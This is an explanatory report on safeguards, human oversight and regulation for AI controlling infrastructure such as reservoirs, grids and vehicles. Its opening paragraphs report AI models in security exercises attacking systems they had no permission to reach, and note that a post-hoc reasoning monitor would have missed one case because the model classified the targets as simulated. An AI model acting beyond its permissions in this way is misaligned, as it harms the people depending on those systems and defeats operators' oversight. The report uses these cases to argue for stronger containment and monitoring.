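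Clearer instructions would help to some extent. Anthropic's prompts had not stated which systems the models could attack, and Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added signs that it had no permission. But AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. This is a strong reason for plants to restrict what an agent can reach, as well as what its instructions allow.

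Monitoring may catch a problem too late or miss it altogether. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of an alert on 28 July, but the unapproved actions had begun three days earlier, and a reservoir's spare supply would not last that long. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. This resembles automation bias in people, and it means a second AI is not necessarily an independent check on the first. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

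### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September 2026 that AI favours attackers for now because defenders cannot use it as freely. An attacker can accept that many of an agent's attempts will fail, but a defender's agent works on systems that other people depend on, so its mistakes can cause harm even when there is no attack.

Defensive software that blocks legitimate commands is a particularly serious problem in a plant. If the software checks 100,000 commands a day and wrongly blocks one in 10,000, it will stop ten legitimate commands every day, and one of them might be an order to start a pump. If a person has to approve each block, the plant avoids some of these mistakes but loses the speed that made automatic defence attractive.

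AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems, detect intrusions and respond to them. It argues that organisations that prepare now can keep an advantage over attackers. This is compatible with Chismon's view, since he was describing the present and the joint work describes what defenders could achieve.

The evidence up to September partly supported the optimists. Martin reported that software makers were fixing weaknesses at record rates, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. But a fix protects a plant only after someone installs it, and many utilities cannot easily stop their equipment to install it, which gives attackers time to study the weakness.

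To support better monitoring, Lee cites a Dragos finding that industrial organisations with a comprehensive view of their operational technology took an average of five days, compared with 42 across the industry, to contain ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays. Dragos sells such monitoring, and organisations that buy it may also have more staff and better plans. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the monitoring, and it didn't test AI.

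Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on the organisation. In 2025, NCSC forecast that some systems would keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number would not. A major software company can use AI to find and fix its own weaknesses before anyone exploits them. A small water utility may have nobody to install fixes, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks such organisations are unlikely to adopt AI-powered defences. For them, AI currently helps attackers more, and disconnecting a controller from the internet may do more good than buying an AI system to guard it.

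## Safeguards that do not depend on a person's attention

Disconnecting a controller from the internet protects it even when nobody is watching the screen. Several other safeguards also work without anyone's attention. Most are older than AI, and some are as simple as a float that cuts power to a motor when the water gets too high.

### Multiplying the layers

An independent protection layer (IPL) is a safeguard that works even if the system it guards and every other safeguard have failed. Engineers estimate the combined effect of these layers with layers of protection analysis, a simplified risk assessment method from the early 1990s. *Understanding IPL Boundaries* (2018), a conference paper, explains that each calculation follows a single cause to a single consequence.

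Suppose an AI model runs the reservoir pump, and once in ten years a fault leaves the pump running when the tank is nearly full. An alarm sounds, but one time in ten the operator fails to stop the pump. A float switch then cuts the power, except for one time in a hundred when it fails too. The expected number of floods per year is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The road therefore floods once in 10,000 years on average. A company with 1,000 such tanks should still expect a flood every ten years.

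Now suppose the operator can see only the faulty AI's display, which shows a normal level and no alarm. The operator will miss the problem every time, so that layer earns no credit:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

The road now floods once in 1,000 years, ten times as often as before, although the plant has the same staff and equipment. If the company also replaced the float switch with software that used the same false reading, the road would flood once in ten years, as often as it would with no safeguards.

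The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, would not count an operator as an independent safeguard if they rely on the control system's own sensor and alarm display, or act through equipment that belongs to another layer of protection (HSE, 2016). It would also not count an operator who has other demands on their time, which rules out most people in a busy control room. Even when an operator qualifies, a basic alarm with an operator response reduces risk by a factor of up to 10, according to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, so a company can assume at best that it will fail one time in ten.

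The method treats each cause separately because the operator may be independent of one fault but not another. Suppose a stuck level sensor causes half of the dangerous faults, and the model causes the other half by making a bad decision while the display shows the true level.

| Cause | How often it happens | Operator fails | Float switch fails | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck sensor | Once in 20 years | Every time | 1 time in 100 | Once in 2,000 years |
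| Bad decision by the model | Once in 20 years | 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 100 | Once in 20,000 years |

Together these failures cause a flood about once in 1,800 years, and the stuck sensor causes ten of every eleven floods. Even a perfect model would barely reduce the total. A second sensor with its own alarm would bring the rate back to about once in 10,000 years, as long as both sensors didn't fail together.

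The float switch's failure figure also depends on maintenance. If the switch seizes once in 50 years on average and a technician tests it every year, a seized switch goes unnoticed for about six months, so it is out of action about 1 per cent of the time. With a test every ten years, that rises to about 9 per cent. *Understanding IPL Boundaries* says the failure figure must cover everything the layer needs to work, which here includes the cable and the relay as well as the float. The paper warns that an organisation that leaves parts out is deluding itself about the risk.

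The AI's failure rate is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. Engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but no comparable record for a newly installed model. It would be safer to assume that the AI has one dangerous fault every year, which gives a flood once in 1,000 years even with both layers working as intended.

### Operating limits, trips and interlocks

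HSE distinguishes between keeping a process within its normal operating limits and automatically ending a hazard that has begun to develop. At the reservoir, the model may set the water level at which the pump starts to between 2 and 3 metres, and the controller ignores any other value. The controller stops the pump at 4 metres. If it fails, the float switch cuts the power at 4.2 metres, 10 centimetres below the level at which the tank overflows. A device that shuts equipment down like this is called a trip. An interlock prevents a dangerous action from starting. For example, it can keep the pump off while its outlet valve is shut, whether the command comes from the model or the operator.

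Safety limits have to be set somewhere the AI cannot change them. For example, a limit in the controller, which staff can change only with a key at the cabinet, works even if an AI agent ignores its instructions.

Limits on individual values can still leave gaps. A model could keep the water level between 2 and 4 metres while switching the pump on and off every minute, which would burn out the motor, so the controller should also limit the number of starts per hour. But very tight limits defeat the purpose of using AI. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC discuss this problem in technical report TR 5469. The edition that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted warns that simple limits can restrict a model so much that it merely imitates the limiter.

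Trips can also cause harm. If the float switch cuts the power when the tank is half empty, the town may be left without water. Plants where a false trip would have serious consequences often use three sensors and shut down only when at least two detect a problem, so a single faulty sensor can neither cause a false shutdown nor prevent a necessary one.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

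If a tank is draining and needs its pump running, cutting the power would make things worse. One solution is to keep a simpler controller ready to take over from the AI. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes this back-up as one of three designs in a draft of TR 5469. The other two are limits on what the AI may do and a vote among several AI models.

At the reservoir, the old two-level rule could be the back-up. The AI proposes an action, and a monitor checks the data going in and the command coming out. If either looks wrong, the monitor disconnects the AI and the old rule runs the pump until someone has investigated. The old rule may use more electricity, but engineers can test it thoroughly because it only compares a reading with two numbers. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the general idea. One of its examples is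 the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight-control software had a back-up based on the older and simpler 747.

The monitor has to switch to the back-up controller early enough for it to succeed. Suppose the tank must never fall below 1.5 metres, because firefighters need that reserve. If the level is falling by 0.8 metres an hour and water takes half an hour to arrive after the pump starts, the monitor must switch while the tank still holds at least 1.9 metres. If it switched at 1.6 metres, the level would fall to 1.2 metres before water arrived, even if the back-up worked correctly.

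Detecting the problem may be the hardest part. TR 5469 suggests looking for inputs unlike the training data, outputs outside a known boundary and signs of uncertainty in the model. But it cautions that models that sort things into categories often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence. A monitor that directly checks the water level doesn't rely on the model's confidence, although it does need a trustworthy level reading.

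Egawa and Mariani propose voting between models for cases where engineers have neither a back-up nor known limits. They recommend that different teams develop the models, using different training data, hardware and sensors. Without those differences, three models may all make the same mistake.

### Letting data out but not in

CISA and its partners recommend designs in which the plant pushes data out to an AI system without giving that system permanent access to the plant. The strictest version is a one-way link with a transmitter at the plant and only a receiver at the other end. The head office can forecast demand from live readings, but no command can travel back along the link, even if an intruder or a misdirected agent takes over the forecasting computer.

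A one-way data link out of the plant works well for advisory AI, but it doesn't stop a wrong forecast from causing harm, because an operator can still type the forecast into the controller. Active AI needs an electronic path back into the plant, or has to run inside it. A company can keep that path narrow, for instance by letting the controller accept only one number between 2 and 3 each hour.

### Falling back without the AI

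CISA and its partners say that every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They advise operating organisations to decide in advance when the AI's performance is too poor for the plant to keep using it, and to plan how staff would bypass or replace it. The reservoir might stop using AI control if its data are more than five minutes old, or if the AI's forecasts have been wrong by more than 15 per cent for two days.

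The conditions for returning to AI control should be stricter than those for leaving it. If control switched in both directions at 15 per cent error, a model whose error hovered around that level could gain and lose control repeatedly, much as a pump with a single target level would keep starting and stopping.

A fallback can also become outdated. The settings of 2 and 4 metres may have suited the town ten years ago but leave too little water now. If the AI manages the tank so efficiently that the company puts off building a second one, a single tank run by the old rule may no longer meet demand on a hot day. The company would then have to count the second tank as part of the cost of a working fallback.

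### Google's cooling system

Google combined many of these safeguards when it let AI control the cooling of its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system. Every five minutes, it sent readings from thousands of sensors to the cloud, where neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use. The AI discarded actions in which it had little confidence or that broke the safety limits set by the operators, then chose the most efficient of the rest. The local control system checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out.

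If the AI broke a safety limit, the system automatically switched to a neutral state, gradually so as not to jolt the equipment. Operators could also switch from AI control back to the conventional rules at any time. Of the eight safety mechanisms that Gamble and Gao list, only this override required a person to notice a problem.

The local check was particularly valuable because an error in the cloud could not switch it off. But Gamble and Gao do not say whether it used different sensors from the AI. If it used the same ones, a false temperature reading might have passed both checks. They also don't report how often the fallback operated or whether it ever failed, so their account is better evidence that the design was sensible than that it was reliable.

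Google began in 2016 with an AI system that only recommended changes to cooling. Operators found the recommendations too much work to carry out and asked for automation. Google then automated the system but kept it within a narrow operating range, giving up some energy savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency over past performance grew from 12 to around 30 per cent over nine months.

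Later work applied the approach to other buildings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo and colleagues reported energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent in trials at two commercial sites. Cooling is a fairly easy test of such designs, because temperatures usually take minutes to become dangerous and servers can shut themselves down if they overheat. A grid operator could not assume that the same five-minute cycle would be fast enough.

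### Why learned models are hard to certify

Safeguards so far mostly keep AI out of the safety function, which is the part of a system that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers this arrangement, the use of AI inside the safety function, and the use of AI to design one. It notes that some international safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

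In conventional certification, engineers specify what a device such as a float switch must do, design it to do that, and test it against each requirement. A learned model gets its behaviour from examples, and nobody can write a complete specification for a task such as recognising a pedestrian. The model may also have too many parameters for a person to check. Training it on more data from ordinary days can make it worse at handling rare emergencies. If it keeps learning after installation, its behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested.

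TR 5469 offers an example of how to classify AI by its effect on safety. The reservoir examples here are additions.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | At the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A model decides when to cut power to the motor |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make automated decisions | A model looks for signs of wear in the float switch |
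| B1 and B2 | Used only while developing the safety system | A model helps engineers design the trip |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A scheduling model affects how often the float switch has to act |
| D | Separated so that it cannot affect the safety function | A chatbot on the office network answers billing questions |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, the report identified no adequate methods at any usage level except D. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III, so a company that cannot verify its model has a strong reason to keep it completely separate from the safety function.

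Simple automatic safeguards are easier to build for a reservoir than for a road. A float can detect high water, but no equally simple device can recognise a child stepping out from behind a bus. TR 5469 acknowledges that AI could offer new ways to reduce risk. Refusing to use a learned model for safety could sometimes lead to deaths. For vehicles, it may be better to use AI to detect danger and keep simpler systems, such as a radar that triggers the brakes, as an additional check.

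The report also cautions that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce risk enough and can even add to it. In its example, an autonomous car drives carefully because of black ice, but the driver hasn't noticed the ice, cannot understand why the car is being so careful, and takes over.

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor series, TS 22440. The first part will set requirements, including for non-AI safety functions around AI systems, according to *Functional safety and AI systems*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body. The comment period for a draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* project listing. For now, a company that builds a learned safety function has little settled guidance on what evidence would be enough.

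### Observability and transfer of control

A second document, ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), sets two conditions for people or other systems to be able to control an AI system. The AI system has to show its state to the controller, and it has to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The reservoir with the stuck sensor fails the first condition even though its stop button works.

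TS 8200 also distinguishes being safe from working as intended. A pump can follow its instructions and still flood the road, and an AI system that has crashed may be harmless if the old controller has taken over. TS 8200 counts uncertain states as unsafe, so if the operator cannot tell whether the pump is running, the plant should not treat the situation as normal. It describes a system as out of control if the system can no longer receive or carry out instructions, for example after losing its connection.

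To transfer control, one party releases it and another takes it over, possibly with a confirmation. Without a confirmation, the AI might release a pump while the operator believes the AI is still running it. The transfer also takes time and effort, which designers should estimate and test. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude from the two ISO/IEC documents that infrastructure should get more autonomy only if people can monitor it, interrupt it and take control in time. That is a reasonable minimum, but the ability to interrupt a system is of little use if interrupting it is unsafe.

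### When stopping is dangerous

Egawa and Mariani give emergency stops and protective stops as examples of safety functions. A person usually triggers an emergency stop, while a protective stop can happen automatically when someone walks too close to a robot. Both suit a robot arm that is harmless when it isn't moving, but other equipment can hurt people by stopping.

| Equipment | What a complete stop does | A safer response |
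|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | A patient who cannot breathe alone gets no air | Keep to the last settings a clinician approved, sound an alarm and have a hand-operated bag ready |
| Grid control | Generation stops following demand | Stop the AI but keep conventional control and automatic protection running |
| Driverless car in a fire lane | The car blocks fire engines | Move slowly to a place where the car obstructs nobody, if its sensors still work |
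| Reservoir pump | The taps eventually run dry | Return to the old two-level rule |

In each case, the safer response is to stop the AI and keep the service running. Operators may not know whether a single red button stops only the AI or the whole service, so a plant may need separate, clearly labelled controls. Otherwise, an operator worried about the AI might hesitate to press a button that could cut off the town's water.

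Stopping the reservoir pump is safe only while the tank can supply the town, so the company should know how many hours the water will last and who will restart the pump before it runs out. TS 8200 also warns that some side effects are irreversible. For example, stopping the pump after an overflow does not remove the water already on the road.

### Stopping tasks that are already queued

Suppose an operator asks an AI agent to prepare the water system for a heatwave. The agent schedules a pump to start at midnight, asks a contractor to open a valve in the morning, and assigns a second agent to adjust a reservoir. An hour later the operator sees a mistake and presses stop. The first agent shuts down, but the midnight command is already in the pump's controller, the contractor still has the request, and the second agent is still working.

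Tsipursky (2026), in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes a drill to test whether a stop command works. Staff give a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including some scheduled for later, and withdraw its permission halfway through. A green light on a dashboard is not enough evidence that the agent stopped, so staff check independently that the queued actions stopped, the delegated tasks ended, the agent's passwords and other credentials no longer worked, and the logs recorded what happened. Tsipursky, who runs a consultancy, also made the same argument about water companies in Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*.

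His broadband article is an opinion piece and reports no test results, but the drill is cheap and its outcome is easy to check. A water company could run it on a spare controller with no pump attached. Staff should read the controller's schedule to see whether the agent has cancelled the midnight command, instead of asking the agent.

Cancelling everything can be dangerous too. If the agent is switching from one supply pipe to another, a stop that arrives after it has closed the first valve but before it has opened the second would cut off the water. TS 8200 includes the computing term "atomic operation" for an operation that happens either completely or not at all. The plant could treat the two valve movements as one atomic operation by having the local controller complete or reverse the change after a stop. Opening the second valve before closing the first would be simpler, if the pipes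 allow it.

### Introducing AI in stages

Engineers can find some problems before the AI controls anything. They start offline, running the model on past data and in a simulator. TR 5469 notes that simulation lets them combine faults that would be too dangerous or expensive to create in reality. Physical tests cover fewer situations but can reveal effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays. CISA and its partners advise starting on test equipment, then moving to more realistic systems that are not in service, before any trial on the live plant.

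In the next stage, the model receives live readings and records what it would have done, while the existing controller still runs the pump. This can expose missing data and strange decisions without putting the town at risk. It cannot fully show what would happen if the model were in charge, because the water level responds to the existing controller's decisions.

The model then gets limited control, perhaps of one pump, within a narrow range and only when extra staff are on duty. If that goes well, the company can widen the range and let the model run all the pumps at any hour. The company should decide beforehand what would send the model back a stage, because managers may be reluctant to give up the savings once they have them.

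Even a long trial provides limited evidence about rare failures. Suppose the model makes one decision a day alongside the old controller for a year, and none is dangerous. By the statistical rule used earlier for accident-free utilities, the true rate could still be as high as three dangerous decisions a year. If the operator fails one time in ten and the float switch fails one time in a hundred, a flood would then occur about once in 330 years, not once in 10,000. A successful trial therefore does not justify removing the float switch.

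The trial's evidence also applies only to the version the company tested. An update may fix one fault and introduce another, so each new version should go through at least the offline stage and some time alongside the old controller. If the supplier updates the model every month, no version will complete a year's trial, and the limits and trips will have to protect against faults in a model that nobody has tested for long.

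## What law and official guidance require

The law may not require a water company to test its AI for a year or to keep its float switch. Legal requirements depend on the country, the sector and sometimes how the supplier describes its product. A company can be fined or ordered to stop for breaking a binding rule but not for ignoring official guidance, although a court or an insurer may later ask why it ignored the guidance.

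### Which AI the European Union treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts its heaviest duties for AI systems on those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into that class. One covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The other covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product.

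The Act covers utilities through its list. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, the list includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The page gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, and the Act's preamble adds systems that monitor water pressure.

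Much therefore depends on the meaning of "safety component", which the EU changed in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a component has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or non-safety aspects of automation is excluded, but any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety counts, whatever its supplier intended.

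A model that cuts power to a reservoir pump before the tank overflows is clearly a safety component. A model that schedules the same pump to save electricity is harder to classify, because its purpose is efficiency but its failure could flood the road. The amended definition leaves open whether to take account of independent safeguards, such as a float switch that stops the pump when the water gets too high. If they count, a company could avoid the high-risk duties by building good ones, which seems a sensible reward. If they don't, the Act would cover much of the AI that runs equipment at waterworks.

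The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the infrastructure category a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once. The European Commission wrote its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) before the July amendment. The guidelines also cannot settle a dispute, because they are non-binding and leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

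Hospital AI falls under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules mostly through product law. EU medical device rules require an outside assessment of most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a program that finds strokes on head scans would normally be high-risk. Annex III of the Act separately lists systems that sort emergency patients by urgency.

William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* also places cars and aircraft on the product route, but only a few of the Act's articles apply to them directly. The EU intends to write equivalent requirements into vehicle and aviation law, so the Act's rules on human oversight do not directly bind the maker of a driverless car. In July the EU moved machinery into the same group, with equivalent rules due by August 2028.

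### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. At the reservoir, the provider is the software supplier and the deployer is the water company.

The provider's duty is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to:

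- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

These abilities overlap with what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. But Article 14 doesn't cover how long a person needs to respond, and on automation bias it requires only awareness. That may not be enough, since seriously wrong advice impaired the reasoning of even physicians trained in AI.

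Article 14 is harder to apply to the operator with the stuck level sensor. The supplier could point to a clear screen, a training manual and a working stop button. An inspector could reply that nobody can "effectively" oversee a tank using only the false reading that misled the AI. The inspector would have the better argument, but the article sets no test to settle the dispute, such as a minimum share of planted faults that an operator must catch.

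The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of a deployer, such as a water company. The company must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough. It must also monitor the system, tell workers before using it at their workplace, and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think following the instructions could create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use.

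That duty to suspend makes a fallback much more important, because a company that can no longer run its pumps without the AI would have to either break the law or cut off the water.

Article 26 sets no minimum number of overseers, does not limit how many systems one person may watch, and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Under this wording, a control room like Waymo's could be adequate or wholly inadequate, depending on how many requests arrive at once.

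Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months of logs is enough to investigate most sudden failures but too little for slow model drift, because it would cover only a quarter of a two-year decline.

### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The final law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

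| AI system | Treatment under the Act | Start of the high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model that stops the reservoir pump before an overflow | High-risk, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Model that schedules the pump to save electricity | High-risk if its failure would endanger health and safety | 2 December 2027, if they apply |
| Software that finds strokes on scans | High-risk, through medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
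| Driving software in a robotaxi | Left mostly to vehicle law | Depends on future vehicle rules |

The European Union justified the delay by citing late technical standards and member states that had not yet set up the necessary authorities. The standards matter because a company that follows an official European standard can presume it meets the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

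Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same type of system, so a supplier that sells its first pump-control model in November 2027 can go on selling that design for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private water company could keep an old model indefinitely. The supplier would also have a reason to avoid major improvements, which would end the exemption.

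Since February 2025, organisations that supply or use AI have had a duty to address their staff's understanding of it. The July amendment softened this duty, so they must now support staff in learning about AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### The guide by CISA and its partners

A more practical document for plant engineers is the guide that CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies published in December 2025. It has four principles:

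1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, how to develop it securely and what staff need to learn.
2. Consider whether AI suits the plant, taking account of the data, the supplier and the existing equipment.
3. Set up governance and testing, with clear responsibilities and regular audits.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes.

Under the second principle, CISA and its partners advise companies to check whether an established technology would do the job before they buy AI. They also advise companies to demand that suppliers disclose what AI their products contain and where the models run, and warn customers if they learn that the AI can give improper advice. Buyers should be able to switch AI features off, and should ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection. A company that asked these questions would be unlikely to buy AI unknowingly when replacing a worn-out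 controller.

The guidance also advises companies to keep an inventory of AI components and the equipment that relies on them. It recommends logging the AI's decisions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines, so that an investigator could tell whether the operator or the model had stopped a pump.

In the guide, CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can hallucinate. This clearly rules out letting a language model decide when to trip a pump, but it is less clear whether it rules out a model that recommends a valve setting to a hurried operator, who then approves it without checking.

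CISA and its partners advise caution with active AI because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They want companies to limit AI's control of equipment without a human in the loop. If AI is changing the control logic itself, they suggest adding points where a person must step in, triggered by a safety threshold, another sensor or a change in the plant's state. This works for a slow process, such as managing a reservoir. Their guide also suggests human approval as a way to handle delays in AI systems, which makes less sense for a fast process because waiting for a person adds to the delay.

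Under the advice on failsafes, companies should provide for a return to conventional or manual control and add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety procedures and emergency plans. They should also update their cyberattack response plans to cover attacks on the AI.

According to its disclaimer, the guide imposes no requirements and does not override existing law. It also acknowledges that international AI standards are mostly designed for office IT, and that explanation tools may not be good enough for industrial plants. The guide recommends human oversight but, like Article 14, sets no minimum standard for it. It does tell companies to measure the AI's ratio of false alarms to true ones, which an auditor could check.

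### United States rules by sector

Congress has passed no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so the rules depend mainly on the sector. The grid has the strictest staffing rules. NERC's reliability standards have been mandatory since 2007, and a company that breaks them can be fined more than $1 million a day. Grid companies must staff the real-time posts in main-grid control rooms with NERC-certified operators, so they cannot simply replace these operators with software.

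Other NERC standards require grid operators to assess the state of the system at least every 30 minutes and to have a monitor that warns staff if the alarm software fails. FirstEnergy had no such monitor in 2003. The monitor requirement applies whether or not the alarm software uses AI, and an inspector can test the monitor by stopping the software and checking whether staff are warned.

But the certificate tests what operators know, not how well they catch a particular AI tool's mistakes. The standards also apply mainly to the high-voltage network. State regulators oversee most local lines, including the kind on which Entergy Louisiana's system automatically reroutes power.

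The water sector has no federal equivalent of NERC's standards. States license the people who run treatment plants, and a 2018 law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to their automated systems. The law doesn't specify which safeguards their AI must have.

In hospitals, the legal requirements depend largely on whether software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI that analyses medical images, usually by comparing it with a similar product already on sale. Makers can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates, so that each one doesn't need a new review.

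A 2016 US law exempts some software from medical device regulation if it advises doctors and lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on it. This makes human judgement a reason for lighter regulation. The evidence on automation bias suggests that being able to review advice is very different from actually reviewing it. In 2022 the FDA published guidance that treated software issuing urgent warnings, such as sepsis alerts, as a device. By then hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's first sepsis model, which the FDA had not reviewed.

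FDA guidance comes closer than Article 14 to recommending a test of the person and the machine together. For devices where a mistake in use could cause serious harm, it recommends trials with at least 15 people from each group of users. These trials are meant to find dangerous mistakes in operating the device, and they need not include cases where the AI gives wrong advice. A trial with only 15 people also has a 46 per cent chance of missing a mistake that one user in 20 would make.

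### The Cybercab and rules for vehicles

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the government can investigate afterwards. Most of those standards concern equipment and crash protection. No federal standard sets how well an automated system must drive, although the regulator can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit query, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. Tesla had told the regulator that the cars met every applicable safety standard. NHTSA is examining the data behind that claim, particularly how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

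An audit query is not a finding that the company broke a rule. This one mainly concerns certification, so even a result in Tesla's favour would not show that the car drives safely. It still matters for human oversight because a passenger in a Cybercab cannot take over, so the safety case cannot rely on handing control to them. If a carmaker can treat standards written for human drivers as irrelevant, removing the controls could also remove some requirements without replacing them.

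States add their own conditions. California, for example, requires companies to answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds. The rule is narrow, but anyone with a telephone log can check whether a company complied.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has largely left AI at utilities to existing regulators, but it has a specific law for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car passes the "self-driving test" only if it can travel safely and legally without a person watching the road in order to intervene. A car that needs a watchful driver, like the one in Tempe, would not pass this test.

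Some self-driving cars may still ask the person inside to take over. The car must give that person enough time to respond and cope if they don't. While the car is driving itself, the person is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, and an authorised company is responsible instead. This addresses Elish's "moral crumple zone", because the law doesn't hold people responsible for driving they were told they need not supervise.

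The safety principles under the Act must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver. The Act leaves much of the detail, including how to measure this, to later regulations. The government planned to bring the full system into force in 2027. The approach would be hard to copy at a waterworks, which has no large population of careful human operators to serve as a benchmark.

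### What the rules leave out

Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the AI Act does not ban fully automated operation, and that laws and policies in this field set broad limits but rarely work out the details. The missing details often determine whether a person can help. For example, Article 14 of the Act covers what an overseer must be able to do, but not how quickly, how often or with how many other alarms sounding.

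AI that affects safety indirectly may also fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. A demand forecast that is too low all summer can empty a reservoir, but the supplier could describe the forecasting system as a planning tool and reasonably conclude that it isn't high-risk. The operator relying on it would then have no legal right to any of the oversight abilities in Article 14.

A water company that gives a general-purpose chatbot a high-risk job can become its legal provider and take on the supplier's duties. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help with documents and technical access. But under the July amendment, it need not help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, which would leave the water company responsible for a model it could not properly examine.

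Outsiders will have trouble finding out which AI systems are in use. Providers register most listed high-risk systems in an EU database, but infrastructure systems go into national registers. Public bodies and companies that provide public services must assess how some high-risk systems affect people's rights, and describe the human oversight, before first using them. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that this duty does not cover critical infrastructure systems. Secrecy protects plants from attackers but makes it harder for a journalist or local council to learn whether AI runs a plant's pumps.

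The Act also sets a high threshold for reporting disruption. An infrastructure failure counts as a serious incident if the disruption is "serious and irreversible", or if it causes other serious harm, such as a death. A four-hour blackout that injures no one might not qualify, even though it could be the best available warning of a worse one.

### Whether the rules should be binding

The best historical argument for binding rules comes from the power grid. NERC's standards were voluntary in 2003, and FirstEnergy had violated several of them before that year's blackout. In 2004 the joint US-Canadian task force made mandatory standards its first recommendation, and Congress passed the necessary law the following year. Large blackouts are too rare for anyone to prove that mandatory standards made the grid safer, but voluntary standards had clearly failed to make FirstEnergy comply.

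Voluntary advice is weakest when a company saves money by ignoring it and other people bear the harm. Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to stay away from schools at certain hours, and Waymo refused. Advice may also help small utilities least, because they have few people to read a 25-page guide and little power to make suppliers answer the questions in it.

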